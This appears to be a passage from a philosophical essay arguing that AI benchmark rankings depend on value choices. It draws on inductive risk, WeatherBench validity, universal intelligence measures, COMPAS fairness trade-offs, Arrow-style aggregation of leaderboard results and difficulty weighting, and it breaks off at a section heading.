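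In the example of the two filters, the break-even point of 5.3 comes from only 100 harmful and 900 harmless prompts. If we treat the filters' errors as independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 13. A careful tester would therefore recommend A to buyers who consider a miss less than 3 times as bad as a wrongful block, recommend B to those who consider it more than 13 times as bad, and make no recommendation to those in between. At 99% confidence the interval widens to between 2.7 and 25, so more buyers get no advice. Choosing a confidence level means weighing the harm of bad advice against the harm of no advice, so Rudner's problem recurs.

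Betz would put the confidence level in the if-clause too, and a tester can publish both intervals. That works for a written report, but not for a headline grade or a leaderboard, which has to put the systems in a single order. A published reply, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims, and that the argument from inductive risk still applies to its work.

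### Writing the assumptions down

Freiesleben and Zezulka's formula, M(F) ∧ A → I, has the same conditional form. Two people who disagree about whether the assumptions A hold can still agree that A and the scores M(F) would together support the inference I.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the formula with a four-step procedure adapted from educational testing. An evaluator states exactly what conclusion the scores are meant to support, lists the assumptions that would make the conclusion follow, gathers evidence for and against each assumption, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

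One of their cases is WeatherBench, a benchmark for global weather forecasts. GraphCast, a neural network, was the first machine learning model to beat HRES, an established operational forecasting system, on several of the benchmark's main metrics. An energy company would need four kinds of assumption to conclude from this result that it should switch to GraphCast, and some have better evidence than others.

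| Type of validity | What the company has to assume | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal | The scores are good estimates of the models' error on new data of the same kind | Strong. The test data change every year |
| External | The results hold up under related conditions | Unclear. High-scoring models fail to reproduce the "butterfly effect", in which tiny differences grow into large ones |
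| Content | The tasks and metrics represent weather forecasting | Strong. Designers chose the tasks on the basis of meteorological theory |
| Consequential | The scores reflect what good and bad forecasts are worth to the user | Depends on the use, and weak for planning energy supply |

The inference fails in the last row. At longer range, GraphCast tends to hedge by blurring its forecasts, and the standard metrics often penalise a missed storm too little. An energy planner also needs uncertainty estimates, which GraphCast doesn't provide. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore reject the inference from a high rank to usefulness, though they think the scores can still inform a decision. WeatherBench also lets users build their own metrics. An energy company could penalise forecasts of too much sunshine more heavily than forecasts of too little, since a shortage of solar power may cause a blackout,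 while a surplus is usually only wasteful.

Meteorologists can test the theoretical assumptions in three of the four rows, but weather data can't supply the value assumption in the fourth. The procedure therefore lets users see and replace the values behind the benchmark's verdict, which is a gain over a bare ranking, but it doesn't remove them. A company that switches to GraphCast has acted on I, which required it to accept A and not just the conditional.

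### Who writes the if-clause

Someone also has to decide which conditional claims to publish. If the claims depend on one number, such as how bad a miss is, a designer can cover every case by giving the break-even point. If they depend on several, the designer can publish the separate results and let readers combine them. A reader who cares ten times as much about weapons as about defamation could reweight AILuminate's violation rates to match. But readers can weigh only what the designers chose to measure, and the designers of version 1.0 left out social bias.

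The if-clause also has to be put into words, and some of those words are thick. Betz acknowledges that the defence of hedged claims does not address this problem. Alexandrova (2018), in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, examines it through what she calls *mixed claims*, which are empirical claims about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. One example is the finding that people with long commutes have lower well-being. Some psychologists define well-being as a surplus of pleasant feelings over unpleasant ones, others as satisfaction with one's life, and others as flourishing. "This training method makes chatbots less harmful" is also a mixed claim.

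A follower of Nagel would rewrite the finding as "if well-being is satisfaction with life, then people with long commutes have less of it". Alexandrova replies that this only moves the value judgement to the choice of definition. The public can't make that choice, because its members disagree and any rule for resolving their disagreement is another value judgement. Researchers can't cover every definition either, because they would have to study well-being as knowledge of God and as a meditative state alongside the psychologists' three definitions.

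Alexandrova thinks handing the choice to philosophers or elected politicians would not work well either, because researchers have to make value choices throughout a study. Those who count only authentic happiness have to decide what makes happiness authentic, then how to measure that, and so on down to the details of the protocol. Scientists also learn about values from facts, and a strict division of labour would waste that knowledge. Developmental psychologists, for example, regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being partly because they know what growing up in an institution does to orphans.

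*Values in science* (Peters 2020) defends the conditional form. Scientists could adopt the majority's definition, report how many people hold each definition, or pick one simply because nobody has studied it yet. Philosophers who ignored what psychologists know about orphans would be doing their job badly, so the division of labour need not waste that knowledge. A clearly stated if-clause also protects against Alexandrova's two main worries, that scientists impose a definition on people who have good reason to reject it and that they don't notice they have chosen one.

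Peters is right that the conditional remains true and neutral despite these objections. Peters also suggests that if defining a concept comes before science and isn't part of it, then psychology can be value-free even though its definitions are not. This suggestion is less helpful to benchmark designers, because a benchmark's tasks and scoring rule are its definition put into practice, so the two can't be separated.

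Alexandrova's point about recurring choices also applies more strongly to benchmarks than Peters allows. AILuminate's raters worked from a written standard, but no standard foresees every borderline answer, so the raters had to decide some cases themselves. A complete if-clause would have to read something like "if 'hateful' means whatever most of these three raters, applying this standard, called hateful". People can accept a claim that begins this way without sharing the raters' values. But the claim is useful only to people who trust the raters' judgement, and most readers want to know which chatbot is less hateful.

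Nagel thought it good advice to ask researchers to state all their value assumptions, but wrote that it "verges on being a counsel of perfection", because people are unaware of many of them. He relied instead on criticism from researchers with different commitments, which corrects bias gradually and never completely.

### What a proof checker settles

Some answers can be graded without raters. A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. When a model submits a proof in the checker's formal language, the result doesn't depend on who runs the program, what they value, or whether they like the model. Nagel remarks that even people who hold extreme views about how social position influences knowledge exempt most of mathematics.

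Inductive risk also nearly disappears, because a well-tested checker is reliable enough that people with very different views about how serious an error would be will accept the same proofs.

An ordinary answer key offers much less, even if a computer applies it. In the ImageNet contest, a model made five guesses about each photograph and got full credit if one matched the stored label. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that for a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would count as correct. A model that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would be marked wrong, although all five might be reasonable for a dog sitting in a street. They cite an estimate that about a fifth of ImageNet's photographs have more than one plausible label. The marking was automatic and consistent, but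 it could still be wrong where the key was doubtful.

The proof checker's guarantee also covers only the formal statement, and whoever translates the original problem into that statement can make mistakes. In Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so a careless translator can turn a hard problem into a trivial or false one. This is an error in carrying out the test, and a competent reader can find and fix it without discussing values.

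The checker can't determine which theorems belong in the test. For example, a benchmark might use 100 theorems, 70 from algebra and 30 from geometry, to test two models, P and Q.

| | Model P | Model Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra theorems proved | 56 of 70 (80%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |
| Geometry theorems proved | 6 of 30 (20%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Score on this benchmark | 62% | 55% |
| Score if each field counts for half | 50% | 65% |

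P wins if algebra makes up more than about 64% of the score, and otherwise Q wins. Even though every proof in the table is certainly correct, the ranking depends on how important the designer thinks algebra is. ImageNet has a similar problem, since 120 of the contest's 1,000 categories are dog breeds. The curators included them to make models pick up on fine detail, but Freiesleben and Zezulka observe that so many dogs can distort conclusions about image classification in general.

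Nagel would not have been troubled by the selection of problems. All scientists study what interests them, and a physiologist who chooses to study body temperature can still measure it objectively. But the physiologist's choice of topic doesn't change the animal's temperature, whereas a benchmark designer's choice of theorems does change the model's score. Nagel's defence therefore supports the claim that P proved 62 of these 100 theorems, but not the claim that P is the better mathematician.

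Marking proofs only as correct or incorrect gives no credit for a proof that people can follow or one that took few resources to find, just as the ImageNet contest gave no credit for using less data.

### A test made of every task

If selection is the problem, one remedy is to include everything. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and takes the range to be every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.

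In their set-up, an agent acts, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and wins the coins if it guesses right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. With biased coins, an intelligent agent should notice the bias and change its guess. Almost any task fits this pattern. The agent's score is

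Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the class.

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves the weight.

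Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because a finite total can't be spread evenly over infinitely many environments. They give simple environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but a test-taker who answered 58 would lose the mark.

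The measure avoids many of the choices that affected the earlier examples, since it contains no list of hazards, no raters and no American spelling. But some choices remain. Legg and Hutter discuss whether an agent that earns a steady 0.9 per step is better than one that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. The explorer's total reward overtakes the other's after 640 steps, so the answer depends on how much more an early reward is worth than a late one. Legg and Hutter want a single definition without adjustable parameters, so instead of setting a discount rate, they admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The preference between early and late rewards is then part of each environment, and the environment's weight determines how much that preference counts.

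Occam's razor is also an odd basis for the weights. It concerns which explanation to believe, whereas the weights in Υ determine how much success in each environment counts. The razor justifies the weights only if simple environments are the ones an agent is likely to meet, which is a theoretical assumption, or the ones where success matters most, which is a value assumption. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

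A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language. In theory the language is that of a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, and anyone who uses the measure has to pick one as the reference machine. Suppose that a maze takes 10 bits to describe and a market takes 20 on one machine, and that these lengths are reversed on another. Agent X gets full reward in the maze and none in the market, and agent Y does the opposite. If these were the only two environments, X would score 1,024 times as much as Y on the first machine, and the ratio would be reversed on the second.

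The standard mathematical answer to this worry is the *invariance theorem*. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so switching machines changes program lengths by at most a constant. This is enough for predicting a sequence, because an ideal predictor based on Kolmogorov complexity makes only a limited number of mistakes on a computable sequence, and changing the machine adds at most a fixed number. It is not enough for scoring agents, because the constant appears in the exponent of each weight, so a 100-bit translator allows a weight to change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

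Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a bad choice of weighting can make even AIXI follow a foolish policy. AIXI is a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined as the one with the highest possible score under a given weighting. They start from any policy that a computer can follow, however foolish, such as always pressing the same button. Then they construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to the policy, and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. A computer can approximate this environment, so it belongs in the test, and some weightings make it outweigh all the others.

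If such a weighting gives the punishing environment 99% of the weight, AIXI expects at most 1% of the maximum reward from doing anything other than pressing the button. It will therefore keep pressing as long as it expects more than that from pressing, even if some other action would earn the maximum. It never discovers its mistake, because the punishing environment looks exactly like an ordinary one while AIXI obeys.

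Any computable policy, including the button-presser, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the evaluator picks a suitable reference machine. The agent that is best by definition on one machine can also score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped propose, is "entirely subjective". They also describe a machine on which all agents tie if they run for a fixed number of steps, because it scrambles each action with a random bit so that nothing an agent does affects its expected reward.

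One way to avoid weighting environments is to rank one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that this rule produces no ranking when every computable environment is included. For any policy, some computable environment rewards exactly that policy and punishes departures from it, so no agent does at least as well as a different one everywhere. Ranking agents across all computable environments therefore requires someone to decide which environments count more.

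These theorems don't show that all reference machines are equally sensible. A language with the button-presser's punishment built in is plainly contrived, and most people would rather use an ordinary one. They would have to choose an actual language in practice anyway. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) explains that the measure can't be computed exactly, so a usable test can only approximate it. But "contrived" needs a definition, and no one has yet found a satisfactory one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes Müller's attempt to identify natural machines from the probability that one machine simulates another, and calls it remarkable but unsuccessful. Another proposal would allow only machines that have a short translator on some reference machine. That would exclude the contrived ones if the reference machine were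 a sensible choice, but someone would still have to choose it.

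## When correct scores support opposite verdicts

Two evaluations can reach opposite verdicts from the same records without either containing a mistake. The best-known case is a 2016 dispute about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. COMPAS is not a benchmark, but the people who tested it had to choose a metric for fairness, much as a benchmark designer would, and they chose different ones.

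### Two audits of one risk score

COMPAS, developed by Northpointe, gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, obtained the scores that Broward County, Florida, recorded in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records to see who was arrested for a new offence within two years. The table gives the results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. "Flagged" means a defendant scored 5 or more.

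| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again (base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged | 2,174 | 854 |
| Share of flagged defendants arrested again (positive predictive value, PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| Share flagged among those not arrested again (false positive rate, FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged among those arrested again (false negative rate, FNR) | 28% | 48% |

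ProPublica based its case on the last two rows. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged, and white defendants who were arrested again were much more likely than Black ones to have gone unflagged. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe's reply relied on PPV, which is the same as precision in the earlier filter example. A flagged defendant had about a 60% chance of being arrested again in either group, so a flag meant roughly the same thing for both. This is called *predictive parity*. Flores and colleagues found that COMPAS also met a related standard, *calibration*, under which people with the same score are equally likely to be arrested again whatever their race.

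All these figures can be correct at once because they measure different things. A judge looking at a flagged defendant wants to know how likely that person is to reoffend, which PPV estimates. Someone who will never reoffend has more reason to ask how often such people are flagged anyway, which is the false positive rate.

### Why the numbers could not all match

The two findings are also connected by simple arithmetic. Take a group of *N* people, a share *p* of whom will be arrested again. A tool with a given FNR rightly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them, and it wrongly flags (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR of the others. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one, so

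(1 − *p*)*N* × FPR = (1 − PPV)/PPV × *pN*(1 − FNR).

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*N* gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, half the people will reoffend. The tool catches 300 of those 500, and since 60% of its flags are right, it also flags 200 of the 500 who won't reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group, a quarter will reoffend. The tool catches 150 of those 250 and wrongly flags 100 of the other 750, a false positive rate of 0.13. The PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, but people who won't reoffend are about three times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

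The COMPAS figures necessarily fit the formula, which gives a false positive rate of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants. If white defendants had kept their own base rate but had the same PPV and FNR as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27.5%. Even with those two measures equal, the gap between the groups' false positive rates would have been about 17 points, compared with the actual 21.

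*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) draws the general conclusion that if two groups have different base rates, a tool with the same positive predictive value for both can't also have the same false positive and false negative rates for both. The only exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly.

A designer can choose which equality to give up, but each choice has a drawback. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants while keeping PPV at 59% would make COMPAS miss about 70% of the Black defendants who are arrested again, up from 28%. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to give up predictive parity instead, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. A judge would then have reason to read the same flag differently depending on the defendant's race.

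The most harmful inequality depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, the gap in false positive rates means that Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve on average about 2.6 months more than their white counterparts. But some risk scores are used to decide who gets extra help, and in that case the same gap would mean more help for Black defendants.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities instead of flags. Its three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 reoffend, that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. No method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

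Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *y* the average score of its reoffenders, and *x* the average score of its non-reoffenders. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of reoffenders, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, or (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). Perfect prediction, with *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, satisfies this equation for any *p*. Otherwise *p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*), so two groups with the same *x* and *y* must also have the same *p*.

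Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can approximately meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend which condition to give up.

### What more data could settle

Part of the COMPAS dispute was about whether ProPublica had done its analysis properly, which could be checked. Critics objected that a score of 5 was too low to count as a flag. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, and the ratio between them grew. A longer criminal record could also explain why some people were wrongly flagged. Chouldechova found that among defendants who were not arrested again, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants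 as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

ProPublica also made a mistake in building its dataset. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that correcting a cut-off date lowers the share of all defendants arrested again from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes PPV substantially but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, as one would expect if the dataset simply had too many reoffenders. The false positive rate is calculated only among people who were not arrested again, and the false negative rate only among those who were, so neither depends on the relative size of the two groups.

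A more serious problem is that the records show arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 60% of each group reoffended, and police caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. The records would then show base rates of 51% and 39%, as they do in Broward County. This case is invented, but if something like it were true, the actual reoffending rates would be equal, and the theorems would no longer rule out a tool that was fair by every measure.

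Better data or a much more accurate tool could therefore shrink the conflict or even remove it. But if the base rates really differ and prediction stays imperfect, data can't show whether it is worse to wrongly flag more people in one group or to let a flag mean different things for different groups. The two sides could agree on conditional claims of the kind Betz recommends and still disagree about COMPAS.

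The formula holds for any classifier that gives yes-or-no answers. A benchmark that compares how a chatbot's safety filter treats speakers of two languages would have the same problem if harmful requests were more common in one language.

### Tasks as voters

COMPAS involved one system and several metrics, but a leaderboard's designers have to combine the results of many systems on many tasks into a single ranking. This resembles an election, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting system meets all of a short list of reasonable requirements.

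Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat models as candidates and tasks as voters. Each task's "vote" is the order in which it places the models. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule that uses only these orders can produce an overall ranking that meets all of the following conditions:

- **Universality.** The rule works for every possible combination of orders.
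- **Pareto efficiency.** If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single task determines the overall ranking whatever happens on the others.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of two models depends only on how they compare with each other on each task, and not on which other models take part.

In practice, the last condition fails most often. Many leaderboards rank models by *win rate*, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins across all tasks. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks.

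| Tasks | Order of A, B and C | Order after D joins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D joins, A and B each win 10 comparisons and C wins 7. Afterwards, B has 19 wins, A has 16, D has 10 and C has 9. B moves ahead of A because it beats D on all nine tasks while A beats D on only six, although nothing about A or B has changed. A designer who counted first places instead would rank A first both times, with four of the nine tasks.

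Averaging scores avoids this problem, because a new model doesn't change the others' averages. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages, which use the size of each difference as well as the order. But a designer who averages scores has to assume that a point on one task is worth a point on another. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes this as following "unspoken utilitarian principles", since utilitarians also add up benefits and let one person's gain make up for another's loss. The paper offers a set of voting rules as alternatives. Zhang and Hardt add that if progress is easier on some tasks than others, an average rewards developers for working on the easy ones.

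### Diversity against stability

Arrow's theorem shows that a benchmark can fail, but not how badly real ones do, so Zhang and Hardt measured two properties of 18 benchmarks. *Diversity* is how much tasks disagree about the order of the models, from 0 (complete agreement) to 1 (orders that look random). *Sensitivity* is how far the overall ranking can move after changes that don't affect the order of the models on any task. For leaderboards based on win rates, they added weaker models and checked whether the order of the top fifth changed. For those based on averages, they replaced some of a task's answer key with random answers.

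Random answers in a task's answer key pull every model's expected score towards chance, which shrinks the gaps between models without reversing them. Suppose model A scores 90% on a yes-or-no task and 60% on a second task, while model B scores 70% on both. A leads on average by 75% to 70%. If 60% of the answers in the first task's key are random, A's expected score on that task falls to 66% and B's to 58%. A still scores higher on that task, but B now leads on average by 64% to 63%.

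More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. For the seven benchmarks based on averages, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity, measured by how many pairs of models changed order, was 0.96. SuperGLUE, a collection of fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst change moved a model by about 9 places out of 28. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst change moved a model by about 85 places out of 100. The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, for the eleven win-rate benchmarks, partly because some scores were missing and had to be estimated.

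These are worst cases. The search could randomise up to 99% of the answers on some tasks, which nobody would do by accident. But with at least half of every answer key left intact, a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still move by about 45 places.

One can also dispute that the changes are irrelevant. Keeping 40% of a task's answer key has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the task's weight by 0.4. So for benchmarks based on averages, sensitivity measures how much the ranking depends on the weights, which helps explain the trade-off. The weights decide which model wins only when the tasks rank the models differently, and a designer who adds tasks to make a benchmark more representative also makes the choice of weights matter more.

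### A circle of three models

Metrics can serve as the voters instead of tasks. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied language models' results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The results came from HELM, an evaluation framework that records whether a model's answers are correct, how long they are and how quickly the model gives them. On the formal logic questions, three models ranked as follows, with shorter times and answers counting as better.

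| Place | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (1.00) |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (1.17) |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

Suppose we say one model beats another when it does better on most metrics. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each comparison is correct, but they form a circle, so no ranking can agree with all of them. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in elections.

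Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. A subject counted if any three of its models formed a cycle under any three of six metrics, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find but not that most comparisons contain one. In their main experiment, which used small sets of models, majority comparisons gave a consistent order about 94% of the time.

Ranking models by their average place prevents cycles but again lets an irrelevant alternative change the order of two other models. On world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding Llama-2 dropped Claude to fifth, behind both. Llama-2 was the least accurate of the 16, but it was faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's place in the speed ranking without affecting GPT-3.5's. Adding a model could reverse the order of two others in this way in 44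 of the 57 subjects.

### When the metrics line up

*Beyond Arrow* is mostly a reply to this kind of pessimism. Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics don't produce every combination. Large models, for instance, tend to be both more accurate and slower. If the rankings have enough structure, majority comparisons give a consistent overall ranking and meet all of Arrow's other conditions.

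The most familiar structure is *single-peakedness*. The orders are single-peaked if someone can arrange the models in a single line so that, on every metric, performance falls in both directions from that metric's best model. Voters who choose among parties on a left-to-right scale often have such preferences. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of these voters, majority comparisons never form a cycle.

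Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 settings, each combining one of 83 sets of models with one of 42 sets of metrics. Single-peakedness held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 settings, or 41%. They also tested two other structures that prevent cycles. One requires that any set of models can be split so that every metric ranks one part entirely above or entirely below the other. The other structure requires that any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models. At least one of the three structures held for all subjects in 1,620 settings.

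The result depends heavily on the number of models and on how ties are broken. The sets contained only three to nine models, far fewer than most leaderboards. With three models and three metrics, even random orders are single-peaked 78% of the time. The real orders were single-peaked in 93% of those cases, more often than chance would produce, but with nine models the share fell to 23%. The 41% figure comes from breaking ties alphabetically, and breaking them randomly lowers it to about 30%.

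A dataset can fail the test and still give a consistent ranking. On OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets for comparing standard machine learning methods by accuracy and computing time, none was single-peaked, but 40 still gave a consistent order. On another 21, one method beat every other even though the rest formed cycles. When there is no overall winner, Gordienko and colleagues suggest publishing a shortlist of the fewest models that each beat every model left off it.

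### Consistent but not neutral

A consistent ranking is easier to defend than a circular one, but someone still chose which metrics to count. One example in *Beyond Arrow*, about questions on human ageing, shows how much that choice can matter.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |
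| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |

These orders are single-peaked, and majority comparisons rank the models as in the table, with the most accurate model last. Accuracy and time put the three models in exactly opposite orders, so they cancel out in every comparison and length decides the result. The overall ranking is therefore the ranking by length, where the largest difference is less than three hundredths of a byte per answer. If a second measure of accuracy that agreed with the first replaced length, the ranking would be equally consistent, but GPT-4-1106-Preview would come first and GPT-3.5 Turbo last.

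Mathematics gives no basis for choosing between the verdicts. Gordienko and colleagues note that a designer can give a metric more weight by counting its vote several times, and that the orders remain single-peaked however many times it is counted. Many weightings can therefore pass the test and still produce different winners. Gordienko and colleagues accept that choosing metrics is part of designing a benchmark.

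Consistency can even be a sign that the voters are too similar. Among the settings that used only accuracy measures, 99% were single-peaked for every subject, compared with 33% of those that included time or length. A designer who wanted a consistent ranking could get one by leaving out the measures on which models differ in interesting ways.

One response is to choose the metrics more carefully. *Metritocracy* (2025) treats the selection of a small set of metrics from a larger one as a problem of representation. If a large enough group of metrics in the full set places a model near the top, the smaller set has to reflect that. This could stop a designer from dropping the metrics on which a favoured model does badly. But someone also had to choose the full set, and the method can't represent metrics they left out. Asking the people affected to set the weights would transfer the choice to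 them without removing it.

### The weight of a question

Even if a designer uses one task and one metric and counts every question equally, the most common kind of question gets the most weight. If most of the questions are easy, for example, the score mostly reflects performance on easy questions, and few designers decide in advance how many questions of each difficulty to include.

The mix of easy and hard questions can determine which model scores higher, as with the algebra and geometry theorems earlier. If model X answers 95% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and model Y answers 90% and 50%, X scores higher overall only when more than two thirds of the questions are easy.

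Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, looked for this effect in 25 popular benchmarks. They estimated each question's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 using item response theory, which treats ability and difficulty as hidden quantities. They calculated how far the questions would have to move, on average, to be spread evenly along the scale. The distance was at least 0.10 for 10 of the 25 benchmarks. It was 0.164 for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 0.178 for ScienceQA, which tests school science.

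The distance also limits how misleading a score can be. Sun and colleagues proved that if one model's lead over another changes by at most *L* per unit of the difficulty scale, its lead on the benchmark differs from its lead under an even spread by at most *L* times the distance. If *L* is 0.5, the limit for MATH-500 is 8.2 percentage points, so a model that leads by more than that under an even spread will also lead on the benchmark. If its lead is smaller, either model could lead on the benchmark.

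The study also found stretches of the scale with no questions. The largest gap in AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a US mathematics competition, covers 18% of the scale. A model could improve at that level of difficulty without its score changing. This is a flaw in the test's execution, and designers can fix it by writing more questions. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions to fit the gaps. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 33% on average.

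Sun and colleagues say that a benchmark's mix of difficulty levels should match its intended use when that use is known, and otherwise recommend an even spread as a neutral default. They support this default with a theorem. Suppose someone knows a model's average lead across the whole difficulty scale but not where on the scale the lead occurs. Any uneven weighting could understate the lead, because the lead might be concentrated where the weight is low. Only an even weighting guarantees that the benchmark shows the full average. They add that this doesn't make an even spread the best choice for every purpose.

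Even as a default, an even spread of questions is less neutral than the theorem suggests. The average lead in the theorem is calculated by weighting the difficulty scale evenly, so it depends heavily on which scale is used. A model of middling ability would fail five questions spaced evenly from −4 to 4 on the usual scale of item response theory about 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% of the time. If difficulty were measured by that failure rate instead, the questions would stay in the same order but be bunched at the two ends, and an even spread would need more of them in between.

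## The regress of judging evaluations by further evaluations

Suppose a company is choosing between two chatbots, and two safety benchmarks rank them differently. Benchmark H, like AILuminate, counts only harmful answers and favors the more cautious chatbot, while Benchmark R also penalizes needless refusals and favors the more helpful one. The company could commission a meta-evaluation to find out which benchmark is better. But the meta-evaluator would need a standard for good safety benchmarks, and supporters of H and R could dispute that standard just as they dispute each other's.

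A sceptic can turn this difficulty into a general argument:

1. Two benchmarks rank the same systems differently because their standards differ, and neither contains a mistake.
2. Anyone who judges between them needs a standard for benchmarks.
3. That standard is either one of the two in dispute or a further one.
4. If it is one of the two, the judge has assumed the answer, and the judgement is circular.
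5. If it is a further standard and the judge doesn't defend it, it is a bare assumption.
6. If the judge does defend it, the defence needs a standard too, and steps 3 to 5 apply again.
7. So every judgement between the two benchmarks is circular, rests on a bare assumption, or needs an endless series of standards.
8. None of these gives the losing side a reason to accept the verdict.

If the meta-evaluator says that a good safety benchmark penalises needless refusals, they are applying R's standard. If they instead favour whichever benchmark agrees with security experts, supporters of R can ask why experts should count for more than users.

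The reasoning up to step 7 is hard to fault, because a line of justification must either go on forever, stop at the claim it was meant to support, or stop somewhere else. The weak points are step 1, which many real disputes don't satisfy, and step 8.

### The argument in Sextus Empiricus

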